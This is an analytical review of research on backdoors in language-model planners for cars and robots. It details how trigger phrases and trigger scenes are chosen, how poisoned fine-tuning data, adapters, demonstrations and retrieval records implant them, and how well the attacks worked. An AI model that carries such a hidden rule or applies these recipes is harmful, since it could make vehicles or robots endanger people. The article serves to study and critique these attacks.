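# Backdoors in language-model planners for autonomous driving and robots

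## How language models plan for cars and robots, and what a backdoor is

A language-model planner is a language model that chooses a vehicle's manoeuvre or a robot's sequence of tasks, which other software then executes. Some planners are multimodal, meaning they take images as well as text. Engineers turned to these models for their general knowledge, which can help in situations that are rare in driving data or that nobody programmed a robot to handle. A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a system. The system behaves normally until a trigger appears, then acts as the attacker chose. The trigger may be a particular word, scene, object, sensor state or retrieved record. In examples constructed for *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?* (Jiao, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a car accelerates towards an obstacle and a household robot puts a knife on a bed.

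### One decision, from the sensors to the steering

*DiLu* (Wen, Fu and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple planner that drives one car on a four-lane motorway in HighwayEnv, a basic traffic simulator. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, makes one decision for each second of driving.

The simulator supplies the position, speed and acceleration of the surrounding vehicles, which in a real car would come from cameras, lidar and radar. A small program inserts these figures into template English sentences. DiLu converts this description into a vector (a list of numbers, chosen so that texts with similar meanings have vectors close together) and searches a store of past cases for the nearest ones. It then assembles the prompt from four parts: fixed instructions about the task and the form of the answer, the current description, the permitted actions, and the retrieved cases with the reasoning used to solve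 them. GPT-3.5 writes out its reasoning step by step and ends with a number. A decoder maps that number to one of five actions: accelerate, hold speed, decelerate, change lane left or change lane right. The car moves, the other traffic responds, and a new description goes into the next prompt. Each decision took 5 to 10 seconds, which is tolerable only because a simulator can pause.

A decision such as "change lane to the left" must be converted into steering movements before a car can carry it out. *LanguageMPC* (2023) translates the model's decision into parameters for a conventional low-level controller. *Bridging Large-Model Reasoning and Real-Time Control via Agentic Fast-Slow Planning* (2026) divides the work in much the same way, on the grounds that a language model lacks the precision and speed to produce a trajectory itself. Its model outputs a few directives, such as LEFT, RIGHT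 or KEEP, along with a driving style that sets the target speed, and a search algorithm works out the path.

An attacker who changes one word of the model's output, from "decelerate" to "accelerate", makes the car speed up, because the controller competently executes the command without checking whether it is wise. Some designs add a check before execution. In *Reason–Imagine–Act* (2026), the language model picks an action template, a learned simulator predicts how several versions of that action would turn out, and the system executes the version with the best safety score and returns the outcome to the language model. How much this protects against a malicious choice depends on whether the check can reject the template altogether or can only pick the least bad version of it.

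### Three designs

DiLu is an example of a text model that reads scene descriptions. Such a model receives only these descriptions, so a trigger on the road can work only if the software that writes them includes it.

A multimodal planner reads the camera images directly. *DriveVer* (2026), a paper on checking planned trajectories, separates models that hand a high-level action to a downstream planner from those that predict the trajectory themselves. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) predicts the trajectory, which makes it a vision-language-action model (one that outputs motion directly). An encoder converts images from several cameras and the car's recent motion into units that the model can process like words. The model writes a short causal explanation of what the situation requires and then a coded trajectory, which a separate decoder turns into about six seconds of waypoints. The trajectory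 is conditioned on the explanation, so corrupted reasoning could carry over into motion. NVIDIA measured a delay of 99 milliseconds from input to output in road tests, so DiLu's slowness is no longer typical of the field. *NaviDriveVLM* (Tao, Taghavi and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between a large model that reasons and a small one trained to plan the motion, because large models are expensive to adapt and small ones reason less well.

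In robots, the model often writes a program instead. *Code as Policies* (2022) showed a language model several commands, each followed by the code that carries it out, and the model then wrote code for new commands by recombining the same function calls. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the current form of this design. The model writes Python that calls perception functions, for instance to outline a named object in a camera image, and control functions, which pass a target position to a motion planner or to a solver that computes the joint angles. *CaP-X* tested 12 recent models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and they succeeded more often when people supplied more powerful ready-made functions. Developers therefore have a reason to import function libraries, including ones they did not write.

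In the original scheme for planners that write programs, the model finishes the program before the robot moves, and the program's branches then determine what runs next, as *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) points out. A harmful branch can therefore stay inactive until the robot's camera detects the object that triggers it, and then run without the model's involvement. The system in that paper instead returns control to the model after each completed motion.

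Commercial vehicles may give the language model a smaller role than any of these. The robotaxi operator Waymo uses a vision-language model that it trained using Google's Gemini and fine-tuned on its own driving data. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), this model can signal that a vehicle ahead is on fire even when the lane is clear. A decoder combines this signal with the output of a faster sensor system to generate the trajectory, which a separate onboard layer then verifies. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the model's contributions "hints" and describes such models as too slow for real-time control. If these company accounts are accurate, findings about a research planner that makes the final driving decision do not carry over directly to a Waymo car. A survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous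 Driving* (2026), similarly distinguishes between using language in training, in live planning and in explaining a manoeuvre afterwards. A hidden rule in a model used only for explanation can falsify the explanation but cannot change how the vehicle drives.

### How developers adapt a model, and where a backdoor gets in

General models often plan poorly without task-specific training. On a two-lane choice in HighwayEnv, Jiao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 chose correctly in 68.8% of cases and Meta's LLaMA-2 in 41.9%. Both reached 100% after fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on examples of a particular task. Each example pairs a scene description with the desired reasoning and decision, and training adjusts the model's weights until its answers resemble the examples. If some of the examples contain a trigger and end in the attacker's decision, the model learns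 that pattern too. GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 date from 2022 and 2023, and newer models may need less help, but a developer who wants a planner for one job still has good reason to fine-tune a model or download one that someone else has fine-tuned.

Retraining every weight takes a lot of computing power, so developers often train an adapter, a small set of added weights that changes the model's behaviour without changing the original weights. The usual method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a layer's weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, so that the layer uses $W + BA$ in place of $W$. With a rank of 8, a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns needs about 65,000 new weights, compared with 16.8 million original ones. Developers can share an adapter as a small file, and a model that loads it takes on the behaviour the adapter learned in training, including any backdoor.

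A demonstration is a worked example in the prompt that shows the model how to answer. It does not change the model's weights, but its effect can be large. Without demonstrations, DiLu's median run ended in a collision before the fifth of 30 steps. With five in each prompt, drawn from a store of 40, nearly every run reached the end. An attacker who can edit the prompt can therefore change how the model drives without altering the model itself.

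DiLu's demonstrations come from a retrieval memory, a store of past cases or facts from which the system fetches entries similar to the current situation and adds them to the prompt. Each record has a key, which describes a scene, and a value, which gives the reasoning that suited it. Wen and colleagues wrote the first five records by hand. After that, the system adds its own. It samples decisions from drives that ended safely, and when a drive ends in a crash, GPT-4 identifies the faulty decision and writes a corrected version for the store. The procedure doesn't require a person to read a record before the planner relies on it. The retrieval step would also help an attacker who planted a record, because it would add that record to the prompt only in scenes that resemble its key.

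A developer who suspects a backdoor and has the time can check demonstrations and stored records by reading them, but nobody can find a hidden rule by reading a model's weights.

### The attacker's three aims

Let $M_0$ be the uncompromised planner and $M_b$ the one with the backdoor. Let $q$ be an ordinary situation, $q+t$ the same situation with the trigger in it, and $a^*$ the decision the attacker wants. In simplified form, the aims that Jiao and colleagues set out are:

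$$M_b(q+t) = a^*$$

$$M_b(q) = M_0(q)$$

$$M_0(q+t) = M_0(q)$$

An ideal backdoor meets three conditions: the trigger produces the attacker's chosen decision, the planner behaves as it would without the backdoor when the trigger is absent, and the trigger does not affect a planner that has no backdoor. An attacker can only approximate these conditions, so Jiao and colleagues write each one as an average error to minimise. The attacker can adjust both the model's weights and the trigger to reduce the first two errors, but only the trigger to reduce the third, because the clean model belongs to someone else.

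The third aim matters for two reasons. Ordinary testing would reveal a phrase that confused every model, so the attacker could not keep it secret. The aim also gives experimenters a control. If the trigger works on the compromised planner but not on the clean one, the planted rule accounts for the difference. Jailbreaks and prompt injections, by contrast, work without a planted rule. The equation fits inserted words better than scenes. A bin in the middle of the road should change a sound planner's decision, so for a physical trigger the sensible requirement is that the clean planner handles the bin properly.

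Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks*, who studied planners that write programs, state the first two aims in nearly the same terms. Their remaining requirement is that the triggers and the defects in the code should be hard to notice. They also leave the model's weights alone and poison its demonstrations. For that reason $M_b$ has to stand for the whole planner, with its prompt, memory and functions, if one definition is to cover both studies. Liu and colleagues write the agent's behaviour as

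$$d = A\big[\arg\max_y F(y \mid T, (I,P), x),\ E\big]$$

where the model $F$ receives a task definition $T$, demonstrations that pair instructions $I$ with programs $P$, and the user's request $x$. It returns the most probable program $y$, and the agent $A$ runs that program in the environment $E$ to produce the behaviour $d$. An attacker can thus interfere through $(I,P)$, through $x$ or through $E$ without touching $F$.

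### Test environments and measures

Four environments recur in this literature. HighwayEnv simulates motorway traffic and gives researchers direct access to vehicle positions and speeds. nuScenes contains recordings of real drives, with camera images. CARLA is a more detailed driving simulator in which researchers can stage scenes that recordings rarely contain. VirtualHome simulates a household where a character executes commands such as walk, grab and put. The simulators allow closed-loop tests, in which the model's decisions change what it observes next, whereas recorded traffic cannot respond to the planner. Recordings also lack labels for the correct manoeuvre. Jiao and colleagues had GPT-4 write both the nuScenes scene descriptions and the reference decisions. They then compared ten of the 50 evaluation cases with the votes of three people and reported about 90% agreement.

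The attack success rate corresponds to the first aim. It is the share of triggered trials in which the attacker's outcome occurs, or $\Pr[M_b(q+t)=a^*]$. In the experiments of Jiao and colleagues, that outcome is a wrong lane choice in HighwayEnv, driving at an obstacle in the nuScenes and CARLA scenes, and a knife on the bed in VirtualHome, whatever else the robot did. The rate needs to be compared with a baseline because a planner can produce the same outcome without a backdoor. The untuned GPT-3.5 erred in about three of ten lane choices, and in a two-lane test an error can easily be the outcome the attacker wants. When the trigger works through a retrieval memory, the rate is the probability that the system fetches the planted record multiplied by the probability that the planner then follows it. A study that reports only the second probability makes the attack look more successful than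 it would be over a whole drive.

Two measures are used for the second aim. Clean performance is the share of correct decisions a backdoored car makes, or of household tasks a backdoored robot completes, when no trigger is present, compared with the same figure for a model fine-tuned without a backdoor. The false activation rate is the share of trials without the trigger in which the backdoor activates. Jiao and colleagues count it only on near-miss scenes, which resemble the trigger scene but should not activate the backdoor, such as a blue bin in the road when the trigger is a grey one. These scenes are a much harder test than ordinary driving, so a rate of 10% on them would not mean that the car misbehaves on a tenth of its journeys.

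For the third aim, the same authors define a benign distinguishability rate, the difference in an uncompromised model's accuracy with and without the trigger words. The attacker wants a value near zero. The measure is coarse because a phrase that spoils some answers and corrects as many others leaves the accuracy unchanged.

### What the attacker must control

An attacker always needs access beforehand to plant the rule, and for some triggers also needs access at run time to make the trigger appear. The routes below come from scenarios considered by Jiao and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues.

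| Controlled beforehand | How the attacker gets that control | What must appear at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fine-tunes a model and publishes it as a good planner | A word in the text input, or a scene in the surroundings; nothing to do if the scene arises by chance |
| Training data | Slips poisoned examples into a developer's fine-tuning set | As for weights |
| Demonstrations | Alters a few of the worked examples that the model receives | A trigger word in the request and a trigger object in the surroundings |
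| Stored records | Adds records to a retrieval memory; in the version of Jiao and colleagues, the attacker has fine-tuned the model as well | A scene similar enough to fetch the record; nothing to do if it arises by chance |
| Software module | Supplies a function with a harmless description, for instance in a system update | A trigger object in the surroundings; nothing to do if one is already there |

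Word triggers are the hardest for an attacker to use at run time. In a planner like DiLu, software inside the vehicle writes the scene description, so a bystander cannot insert a phrase. Jiao and colleagues therefore classify their word attack as requiring intrusion into the running system, and an attacker with that much access might have simpler ways to cause a crash. A scene trigger needs no such access. The attacker can put an object by the roadside or wait for the trigger scene to occur, though waiting gives the attacker no control over when the backdoor fires or in whose car.

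## Trigger words in the planner's text input

A word trigger is a word, phrase or string of characters that activates the backdoor when it appears in the planner's text input. *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025), a survey of backdoors and reasoning in language models, calls these explicit triggers, to distinguish them from implicit ones such as a writing style or sentence structure. Experimenters can easily test a word trigger by adding it to a question, leaving everything else unchanged, and seeing whether the planner's decision changes.

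The main test on planners is the word-injection attack that Jiao and colleagues presented at the 2025 ICLR conference. It is part of their BALD framework, which also includes attacks through described scenes and retrieval memories. The attacker controls the model's weights beforehand and its prompt text at run time.

### Choosing the phrase and planting the rule

The attacker needs a phrase that ordinary scene descriptions never contain and that a clean model ignores. Fine-tuning a model to test each candidate phrase would be slow and expensive, so Jiao and colleagues test the phrases in examples placed in a prompt. They rely on earlier theoretical work that treats learning from such examples as an implicit form of fine-tuning. The analogy is loose, but the attacker only uses it to tell good phrases from bad ones.

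The method for finding candidate triggers comes from Xiang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), whose *BadChain* attack poisons only the prompt. They asked a language model for a rare phrase of two to five words that would leave the answers unchanged when added to a list of questions. One result was "in arcane parlance", which also appears in the examples of Jiao and colleagues. Rarity keeps the backdoor from firing by accident. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026), which concerns chatbots, uses the trigger word "dormant". In the three collections of conversations it covers, "the" has a frequency between 0.93 and nearly 1, so a backdoor tied to that word would fire almost constantly.

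Once the phrase works in demonstrations, the attacker settles on it and writes the poisoned training examples. Each example has the phrase in its input, reasoning that assigns the phrase a false meaning, and a decision based on that meaning. The attacker mixes these with ordinary examples and fine-tunes the model. Jiao and colleagues trained an adapter for LLaMA-2, whose weights are public, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 through OpenAI's and Google's commercial services. Neither service prevented them from planting the backdoor.

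### A wrong comparison between two lanes

In the HighwayEnv task, the prompt gives the time to collision for each of two lanes and instructs the model to choose the lane with the longer time. Time to collision is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the car is closing that gap. In Jiao and colleagues' example, the car is in the left lane, and the time is 1.2 seconds there and 4.2 seconds in the right lane.

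A clean planner lists the available lanes, compares their times to collision and moves right. When the trigger phrase is attached to the left lane, the backdoored planner also starts by listing the lanes. In its second step, it cites a rule tied to the phrase and wrongly states that the left lane has the longer time. It picks the left lane in the third step, so the car stays in that lane and will hit the vehicle ahead in 1.2 seconds unless one of them changes speed.

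Only the comparison is wrong. The last step applies the correct rule to a false premise, and the way a language model generates text explains why the error carries through. The model writes each word on the basis of everything before it, including its own reasoning. If $x$ is the reasoning, $a$ the decision and $q+t$ the situation with the trigger, then

$$P(x,a \mid q+t) = P(x \mid q+t)\;P(a \mid q+t,\,x)$$

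The model has already learned the second factor, choosing whichever lane its comparison favours, from ordinary training examples. An attacker who corrupts the first factor therefore needs little further effort to control the decision, and the output will include a coherent explanation for it.

*BadChain* supports this with experiments on four models that had no task-specific training. Xiang and colleagues put a few poisoned demonstrations in the models' prompts and tested them on six sets of arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic questions. In the arithmetic sets, the planted step multiplied the result by 2.1. The average attack success rate was 76.6% for LLaMA-2, 85.1% for GPT-3.5, 87.1% for PaLM 2 and 97.0% for GPT-4. These figures count every answer that included the planted step, even if an earlier mistake made the final number differ from the one the attacker intended. When the demonstrations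 contained the trigger and the wrong answer but no false step to connect them, the success rate never exceeded 18.3%.

Randomly reordering the steps within each demonstration also weakened the attack. On grade-school maths questions, GPT-4's rate fell from 97.0% to 37.7%. Its accuracy with clean demonstrations fell from 91.2% to 83.6%, so reordering may have weakened the attack partly by damaging the model's reasoning in general. Better reasoners may be easier to attack in this way, since GPT-4 was both the most accurate and the most susceptible of the four models, but four models are too few to establish a trend. *ReShift* (2026) also redirects the model's reasoning, but in newer models that take images, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B. These are general models, not planners.

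### The BALD experiments

Jiao and colleagues used GPT-3.5, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, and PaLM 2. The HighwayEnv test is the two-lane choice. Each of the 50 nuScenes evaluation scenes comes with a written description, the car's speed and a navigation instruction, and the model picks from the same five actions that DiLu uses. In VirtualHome, a GPT model wrote programs for ten household tasks, in three runs.

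The table compares word injection with *BadChain*, which Jiao and colleagues ran on the same three models after ordinary fine-tuning. An attack succeeds when the planner chooses the wrong lane in HighwayEnv or makes a dangerous manoeuvre, such as driving at an obstacle, in nuScenes.

| Test | Model | Clean accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | Clean accuracy, word backdoor | Attack success, word backdoor | Attack success, *BadChain* |
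|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighwayEnv | GPT-3.5 | 100.0% | 99.2% | 100% | 12.9% |
| HighwayEnv | LLaMA-2 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100% | 48.4% |
| HighwayEnv | PaLM 2 | 99.2% | 96.8% | 100% | 5.6% |
| nuScenes | GPT-3.5 | 72.0% | 74.0% | 100% | 22.0% |
| nuScenes | LLaMA-2 | 70.0% | 74.0% | 100% | 26.0% |
| nuScenes | PaLM 2 | 74.0% | 72.0% | 100% | 10.0% |

The backdoor did not visibly reduce clean performance. Each nuScenes scene counts for two percentage points, so the two accuracy columns differ by one or two scenes in either direction. A developer who compared the two versions on ordinary driving would have no reason to suspect the backdoored one.

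The perfect success rates are not very surprising, because the planted behaviour is so simple. In a nuScenes example from the retrieval version of the attack, which uses the same phrase, the reasoning includes the rule that the phrase means accelerating whatever the situation. The model can follow that rule without understanding the scene. Similarly, the household robot put a knife on the bed in every triggered trial but completed only 47% of its ordinary tasks (a robot with ordinary fine-tuning completed 40%), because one fixed routine is easier to learn than ten different chores. The true success rate may also be below 100%, since 50 successes in 50 trials are compatible with a rate of about 94%.

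Clean accuracy on nuScenes measures agreement with GPT-4's reference decisions, not safe driving. GPT-4 chose to decelerate in six of the ten scenes that people checked. If the other 40 scenes have a similar mix, a model that always decelerated would score about 60%, not far below the fine-tuned models. According to the list of data splits, the 50 ordinary training scenes were also used to build the test sets for attack success and false activation, so some triggered tests may have used scenes that the model had already seen in clean form. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation sets are small, and they ran every experiment in simulators or on recorded data.

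Jiao and colleagues also checked whether the phrase disturbs models without a backdoor. It changed accuracy by less than five percentage points in HighwayEnv, but in nuScenes by 8 points for the fine-tuned PaLM 2 and 10 points for the untuned GPT-3.5. They call the impact very limited, but ten points is five of the 50 scenes, and a set that small is not enough to tell whether the phrase or chance caused the change. They give no false activation rate for word injection, so it is unclear whether half the phrase, or a paraphrase of it, would also trigger the backdoor.

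### How much poisoned data the attack needs

An attacker who slips poisoned examples into another developer's training data has to keep the number low, while one who publishes a finished model can use as many as the model will tolerate. Jiao and colleagues found that poisoning 7.5% of the data was enough for nearly 100% success on both LLaMA-2 and GPT-3.5. That is about 75 examples in a fine-tuning set of 1,000. Someone who read the whole set would probably notice the same odd phrase in 75 descriptions, but someone who spot-checked ten examples would have close to an even chance of missing them all.

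*BadChain* needs no poisoned training data, but the table shows that it succeeds less often than the attack that does. Its success rate on the fine-tuned planners ranged from 5.6% to 48.4%, compared with averages above 76% on untuned models answering general questions. The 5.6% result, for PaLM 2, gives little reason to think the trigger had any effect, because the same model got 16.1% of ordinary HighwayEnv scenes wrong with the poisoned demonstrations in its prompt. Jiao and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes a model much more resistant to poisoned demonstrations. This is plausible, since hundreds of training examples have already taught the model how to reason about lanes. However, the *BadChain* attacker controls only the prompt, while the other attacker controls the weights, so the comparison measures the value of controlling the weights more than the quality of either method.

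### Getting the phrase into a running system

Both attacks require the phrase to be in the query when the planner makes its decision. *FlowHijack* (2026), a study of robot models that output actions directly, recommends avoiding text triggers because an adversary can't easily add them to a user's prompt without detection. In the lane-choice task, an intruder able to insert the phrase could instead swap the two times to collision, which would make even a planner without a backdoor choose the wrong lane. The backdoor adds only concealment. Because the numbers in the description stay true, an investigator who compared them with the sensor logs would find nothing unusual except an odd phrase in the description.

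The objection is weaker where people can add text to the planner's input. Liu and colleagues tested their attack on a commercial vehicle in which a human driver gave GPT-3.5 navigation commands through prompts, so an occupant's words can reach a planner, but the occupant still has to say the phrase. An attacker who did so as a passenger would be in danger, unlike one who sent commands to a warehouse robot or an empty delivery vehicle. An innocent passenger is very unlikely to say "in arcane parlance" by chance. The phrase's position may also matter. When Xiang and colleagues moved their trigger from the end of a maths question to the middle, GPT-4's rate fell from 97.0% to 6.0%, although it stayed at 99% or above on multiple-choice commonsense questions. A model fine-tuned on the phrase might be less sensitive to its position, but Jiao and colleagues did not test this.

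A trigger can be a phrase that people might plausibly say. In *TrapVLA*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to write natural openings for a robot's instructions, such as "Based on the task description," and kept those that were most predictable to a language model. Each of four openings caused a different failure, such as closing the gripper too early or releasing the object in the wrong place. On a real robot arm running the model π0.5, with 30 trials per condition, the intended failure occurred in 93% to 100% of triggered trials. Without a trigger, the backdoored model succeeded in 93.3% of trials on one task, compared with 96.7% for a model without the backdoor. Both models succeeded in every trial on the other task.

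This result qualifies another claim in *FlowHijack*, that models of this kind respond only weakly to subtle changes in text. Liu, Lin and colleagues saw some of this weak response in a second model, OpenVLA-OFT. After ordinary poisoned training, it almost never opened its gripper early, but it did so in more than 95% of triggered trials once they trained it specifically on the difference between triggered and normal actions. Natural wording also brings back the risk of accidental triggering, since a user may say "Based on the task description," for innocent reasons. The clean scores come from instructions with no opening phrase, so they don't measure how the arm responds to a harmless opening that resembles a trigger.

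Another possible trigger is the language of the request. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combined graffiti in the camera image with a question translated from English into another language, such as Chinese. The change of language accounted for nearly all of the attack's success. Averaged over three poisoning levels, it succeeded alone in 85% of trials on the smaller of two driving models and 95% on the larger, while graffiti alone succeeded in 30% and 12%. A passenger could therefore activate such a backdoor by speaking their own language. However, the models only answer questions about driving and do not control a car, and the study counts an attack as successful when the model outputs a target text. Both models are also small, at 235 million and 769 million parameters. Every individual success rate in the study is a multiple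 of 5%, which would fit a test set of only 20 triggered items.

*You Are the Trigger* (2026) deals with backdoors activated by a speaker's voice, which would not require anyone to say anything unusual. They could matter for a model that takes audio directly, but a text planner receives only a transcript, which doesn't contain the voice.

Text in the surroundings gives an outsider a more promising way to insert a trigger word. When a vision-language model describes the scene, words on the street can end up in the planner's prompt. One of the nuScenes descriptions that Jiao and colleagues print, for example, mentions the word "SLOW" painted on the road. An attacker could try displaying a trigger phrase on a placard, but the vision-language model would have to copy the phrase word for word, and Jiao and colleagues did not test this. The method would not work in HighwayEnv, where the descriptions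 are template sentences that cannot include text from a placard. If the placard worked elsewhere, the attacker would no longer need access to the running system, and the word trigger would in practice be a visible object.

The last possible source of a trigger word is the model's own output. In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, the conversation leads a chatbot to use the trigger word, which then activates the backdoor in a later turn. A planner that includes its earlier reasoning in the next prompt could activate its own backdoor in a similar way, but something in the scene would first have to lead it to use the word. The retrieval version of BALD instead gets the trigger phrase into the prompt by storing it in a record that the planner retrieves.

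A word can also switch another trigger on or off. In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026), the main trigger is a robot arm's starting pose, and a marker at the end of the instruction determines whether that pose activates the backdoor. The training data pairs the pose with harmful actions under one marker and with normal actions under another, each in 10% of the demonstrations. An attacker with access to the instructions could add the second marker during an inspection so that the robot acts normally even if the inspector starts the arm in the trigger pose.

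## Described scenes as triggers

A scene trigger is a situation, such as a grey rubbish bin in the car's lane, that activates the backdoor regardless of how it is worded in the scene description. "A grey bin blocks the lane" and "there is a small grey trash can directly ahead" should have the same effect. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) calls such triggers semantic, and triggers made of fixed words or characters syntactic. The car's perception system writes the trigger into the prompt when the bin comes into view, so the attacker needs no access to the running system.

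Some researchers use "semantic" more loosely, to include triggers that depend on specific words. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), a semantic trigger is a set of one to five ordinary keywords that must all appear somewhere in a user's query. The keywords can come in any order, and longer sets cause fewer false activations, but replacing one keyword with a synonym removes the trigger.

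Some evidence suggests that models can learn more than a trigger's wording. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to misbehave when its instructions contained "it looks like a duck". That phrase produced misaligned answers 17.5% of the time, and "it quacks like a duck", which the model had not seen in training, produced them 23.8% of the time. The two phrases share most of their words, so the result is better evidence that the trigger still works after small changes than that the model grasps its meaning.

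A scene is harder to plant as a trigger than a phrase. A trigger phrase such as "in arcane parlance" appears in every poisoned example and nowhere else, so it is easy to learn. A description of a grey bin in the road shares almost all its words with descriptions of other obstacles, and a competent planner already slows down for those. Training has to reverse that behavior for grey bins while preserving it for blue bins and mailboxes. Jiao and colleagues, whose BALD framework includes the main test of scene triggers on language-model planners, compare the task to safety training in reverse. A chatbot can learn to refuse harmful requests however people phrase them, so a model can evidently tie a response to a kind of situation.

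### Building the poisoned examples

Jiao and colleagues used Scenic, a programming language for describing traffic scenes, to define a scene with a grey bin in front of the car. They sampled many versions of it in the CARLA simulator. GPT-4 received images from a camera on the simulated car, along with a speed and a navigation instruction, and wrote a description, some reasoning and a decision. The researchers included the speed and instruction to add variety, because GPT-4 tended to choose cautious actions without them. This produced 42 instances. In the prompt, they told GPT-4 that a grey bin was always in the lane and that it should invent one if it couldn't see it, so some descriptions may mention a bin that is not visible in the images.

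A language model then changed each decision to "accelerate" and rewrote the reasoning to fit. In one example, the car is travelling at 6 mph on a wet road. The model wrote that the usual response would be to avoid the bin or stop, but that accelerating would keep traffic moving. Jiao and colleagues preferred such arguments to openly malicious text because harmful text in fine-tuning data can weaken a model's safety training in general, which might reveal the backdoor.

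They also added 21 near-miss scenes, in which the language model changed the colour of the bin or replaced it with another object, such as a mailbox or a football, but kept the sensible decision unchanged. *BEAT* (2025) applies contrastive training to camera images.

The last measure was a pair of contrasting reasoning formats. Both start with a description of the current situation and whether it satisfies an invented rule about grey bins. If it does, the next step is labelled as a special kind of reasoning and the final decision is to accelerate; if it doesn't, the label is normal reasoning and the final decision is the sensible one.

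### Why near-miss scenes were not enough

Jiao and colleagues added the three measures to GPT-3.5's training one at a time. False activation here means accelerating in a near-miss scene.

| Training examples | Attack success | False activation | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger scenes with none of the three measures | 94% | 96% | 66% |
| Reasoning rewritten by a language model | 80% | 72% | 60% |
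| Rewritten reasoning and near-miss scenes | 18% | 10% | 54% |
| Rewritten reasoning, near-miss scenes and contrasting formats | 78% | 12% | 64% |

Without any of the measures, the planner accelerated at near-miss objects slightly more often than at grey bins. It had apparently learned to accelerate at obstacles in general, because nothing in the poisoned examples indicated that the colour or the type of object mattered.

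Near-miss scenes made the planner more cautious but no better at telling them apart from trigger scenes. The difference between the success rate and the false activation rate was 8 percentage points both before and after Jiao and colleagues added the near-miss scenes. A likely reason is that a grey-bin example and its near-miss counterpart differ by only a word or two in a long description, yet end in opposite decisions. If the reasoning doesn't consistently identify the word that matters, the model can most easily reduce its errors by going back to slowing down for everything, as it would have before the poisoning.

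The contrasting formats widened the difference to 66 points. They make the model write down whether the scene fits the rule before it considers what to do, and that answer influences the decision, as the false lane comparison does in the word attack. Jiao and colleagues did not test the contrasting formats without near-miss scenes, so how much the formats contribute on their own is unknown.

The formats also make the backdoor easier to discover. If the model behaves as trained, its output for a scene with a blue bin will include an explanation that the scene does not satisfy a rule about grey ones. A developer who reads that explanation learns what the trigger is, even though the car behaved correctly in the test. The attack therefore relies on nobody reading the planner's reasoning for scenes that almost match the trigger.

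Jiao and colleagues used two trigger scenes for each near-miss scene by default. They found that a higher proportion of trigger scenes raised the success rate but made the attack less stealthy.

False activation was also a problem in a study of driving agents that contain no language model. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, used the manoeuvres of other cars as triggers for agents trained by reinforcement learning, which teaches a system through rewards. One trigger was two cars passing the agent's car at the same time. Their definition of such a scene is exact:

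$$\Phi = \bigwedge_{i=1}^{2} \mathbf{F}_{[t_i^s,\;t_i^e]}\;\mu_i(t)$$

Here $\mu_i(t)$ is true if car $i$ is inside a specified region at time $t$, $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some moment in this interval", and $\bigwedge$ requires the condition to hold for both cars. A score measures how well a manoeuvre satisfies the formula. Manoeuvres with positive scores count as triggers, and those that score −15 or lower supply the near-miss scenes.

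Without near-miss training, a single passing car could set off the backdoor. These agents failed to reach their destination in 78% to 100% of near-miss runs, compared with 0% to 13% for agents with the training. Clean agents failed in about 20% of runs on the two harder maps, so the failures that remained after near-miss training may not have been backdoor activations. But the test reused the vehicle set-ups that had produced the near-miss training scenes, and failure rates after training might be higher for unfamiliar manoeuvres.

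Near-miss training did not weaken this attack, although it weakened the one on GPT-3.5. Two cars passing together still caused failure in every run, possibly because these agents learned to drive entirely from the poisoned dataset and so had no earlier behavior to revert to. The dataset also contained as many near-miss runs as poisoned ones.

### Results on the driving tests

Jiao and colleagues tested scene triggers with all three measures in place, on the same three models they had used for word triggers. An attack again counted as successful if the model chose the wrong lane or drove at the obstacle.

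| Test | Model | Attack success | False activation | Clean accuracy, scene backdoor | Clean accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighwayEnv | GPT-3.5 | 95.1% | 13.1% | 78.0% | 100.0% |
| HighwayEnv | LLaMA-2 | 74.2% | 22.6% | 93.5% | 100.0% |
| HighwayEnv | PaLM 2 | 100.0% | 42.0% | 80.6% | 99.2% |
| nuScenes | GPT-3.5 | 78.0% | 12.0% | 64.0% | 72.0% |
| nuScenes | LLaMA-2 | 86.0% | 16.0% | 66.0% | 70.0% |
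| nuScenes | PaLM 2 | 36.0% | 2.0% | 70.0% | 74.0% |

Jiao and colleagues' abstract reports success rates "exceeding 65%" and up to 90%, but these results range from 36% to 100%, with an average of 78.2%. Both extremes come from PaLM 2. On nuScenes, it rarely accelerated at the wrong object but missed most of the grey bins. In HighwayEnv, it never missed the trigger but also activated in 42% of near-miss scenes, so the 100% success rate alone doesn't show how well the attack worked. GPT-3.5 in HighwayEnv has the largest difference between success and false activation, at 82 percentage points.

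With the scene backdoor, GPT-3.5's clean accuracy in HighwayEnv fell from 100% to 78%, and PaLM 2's fell by almost 19 points. The word backdoor lowered these models' accuracy by no more than about 2 points. Jiao and colleagues note that planners with a scene backdoor still do better than models without any fine-tuning in all six cases, although for PaLM 2 on nuScenes the margin is only two scenes out of 50. But their attacker hopes to publish a model that performs about as well as an honestly fine-tuned one, and a developer who compared the two in HighwayEnv would probably reject the model with the backdoor.

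The nuScenes success rates measure how the planners respond to text. A language model created the triggered tests by adding a sentence about a grey bin to existing scene descriptions, and the recorded streets had no such bin. On a real road, the perception system would first have to notice the bin and report its colour. The success rates in the table would have to be multiplied by the probability of that happening, which the study does not measure.

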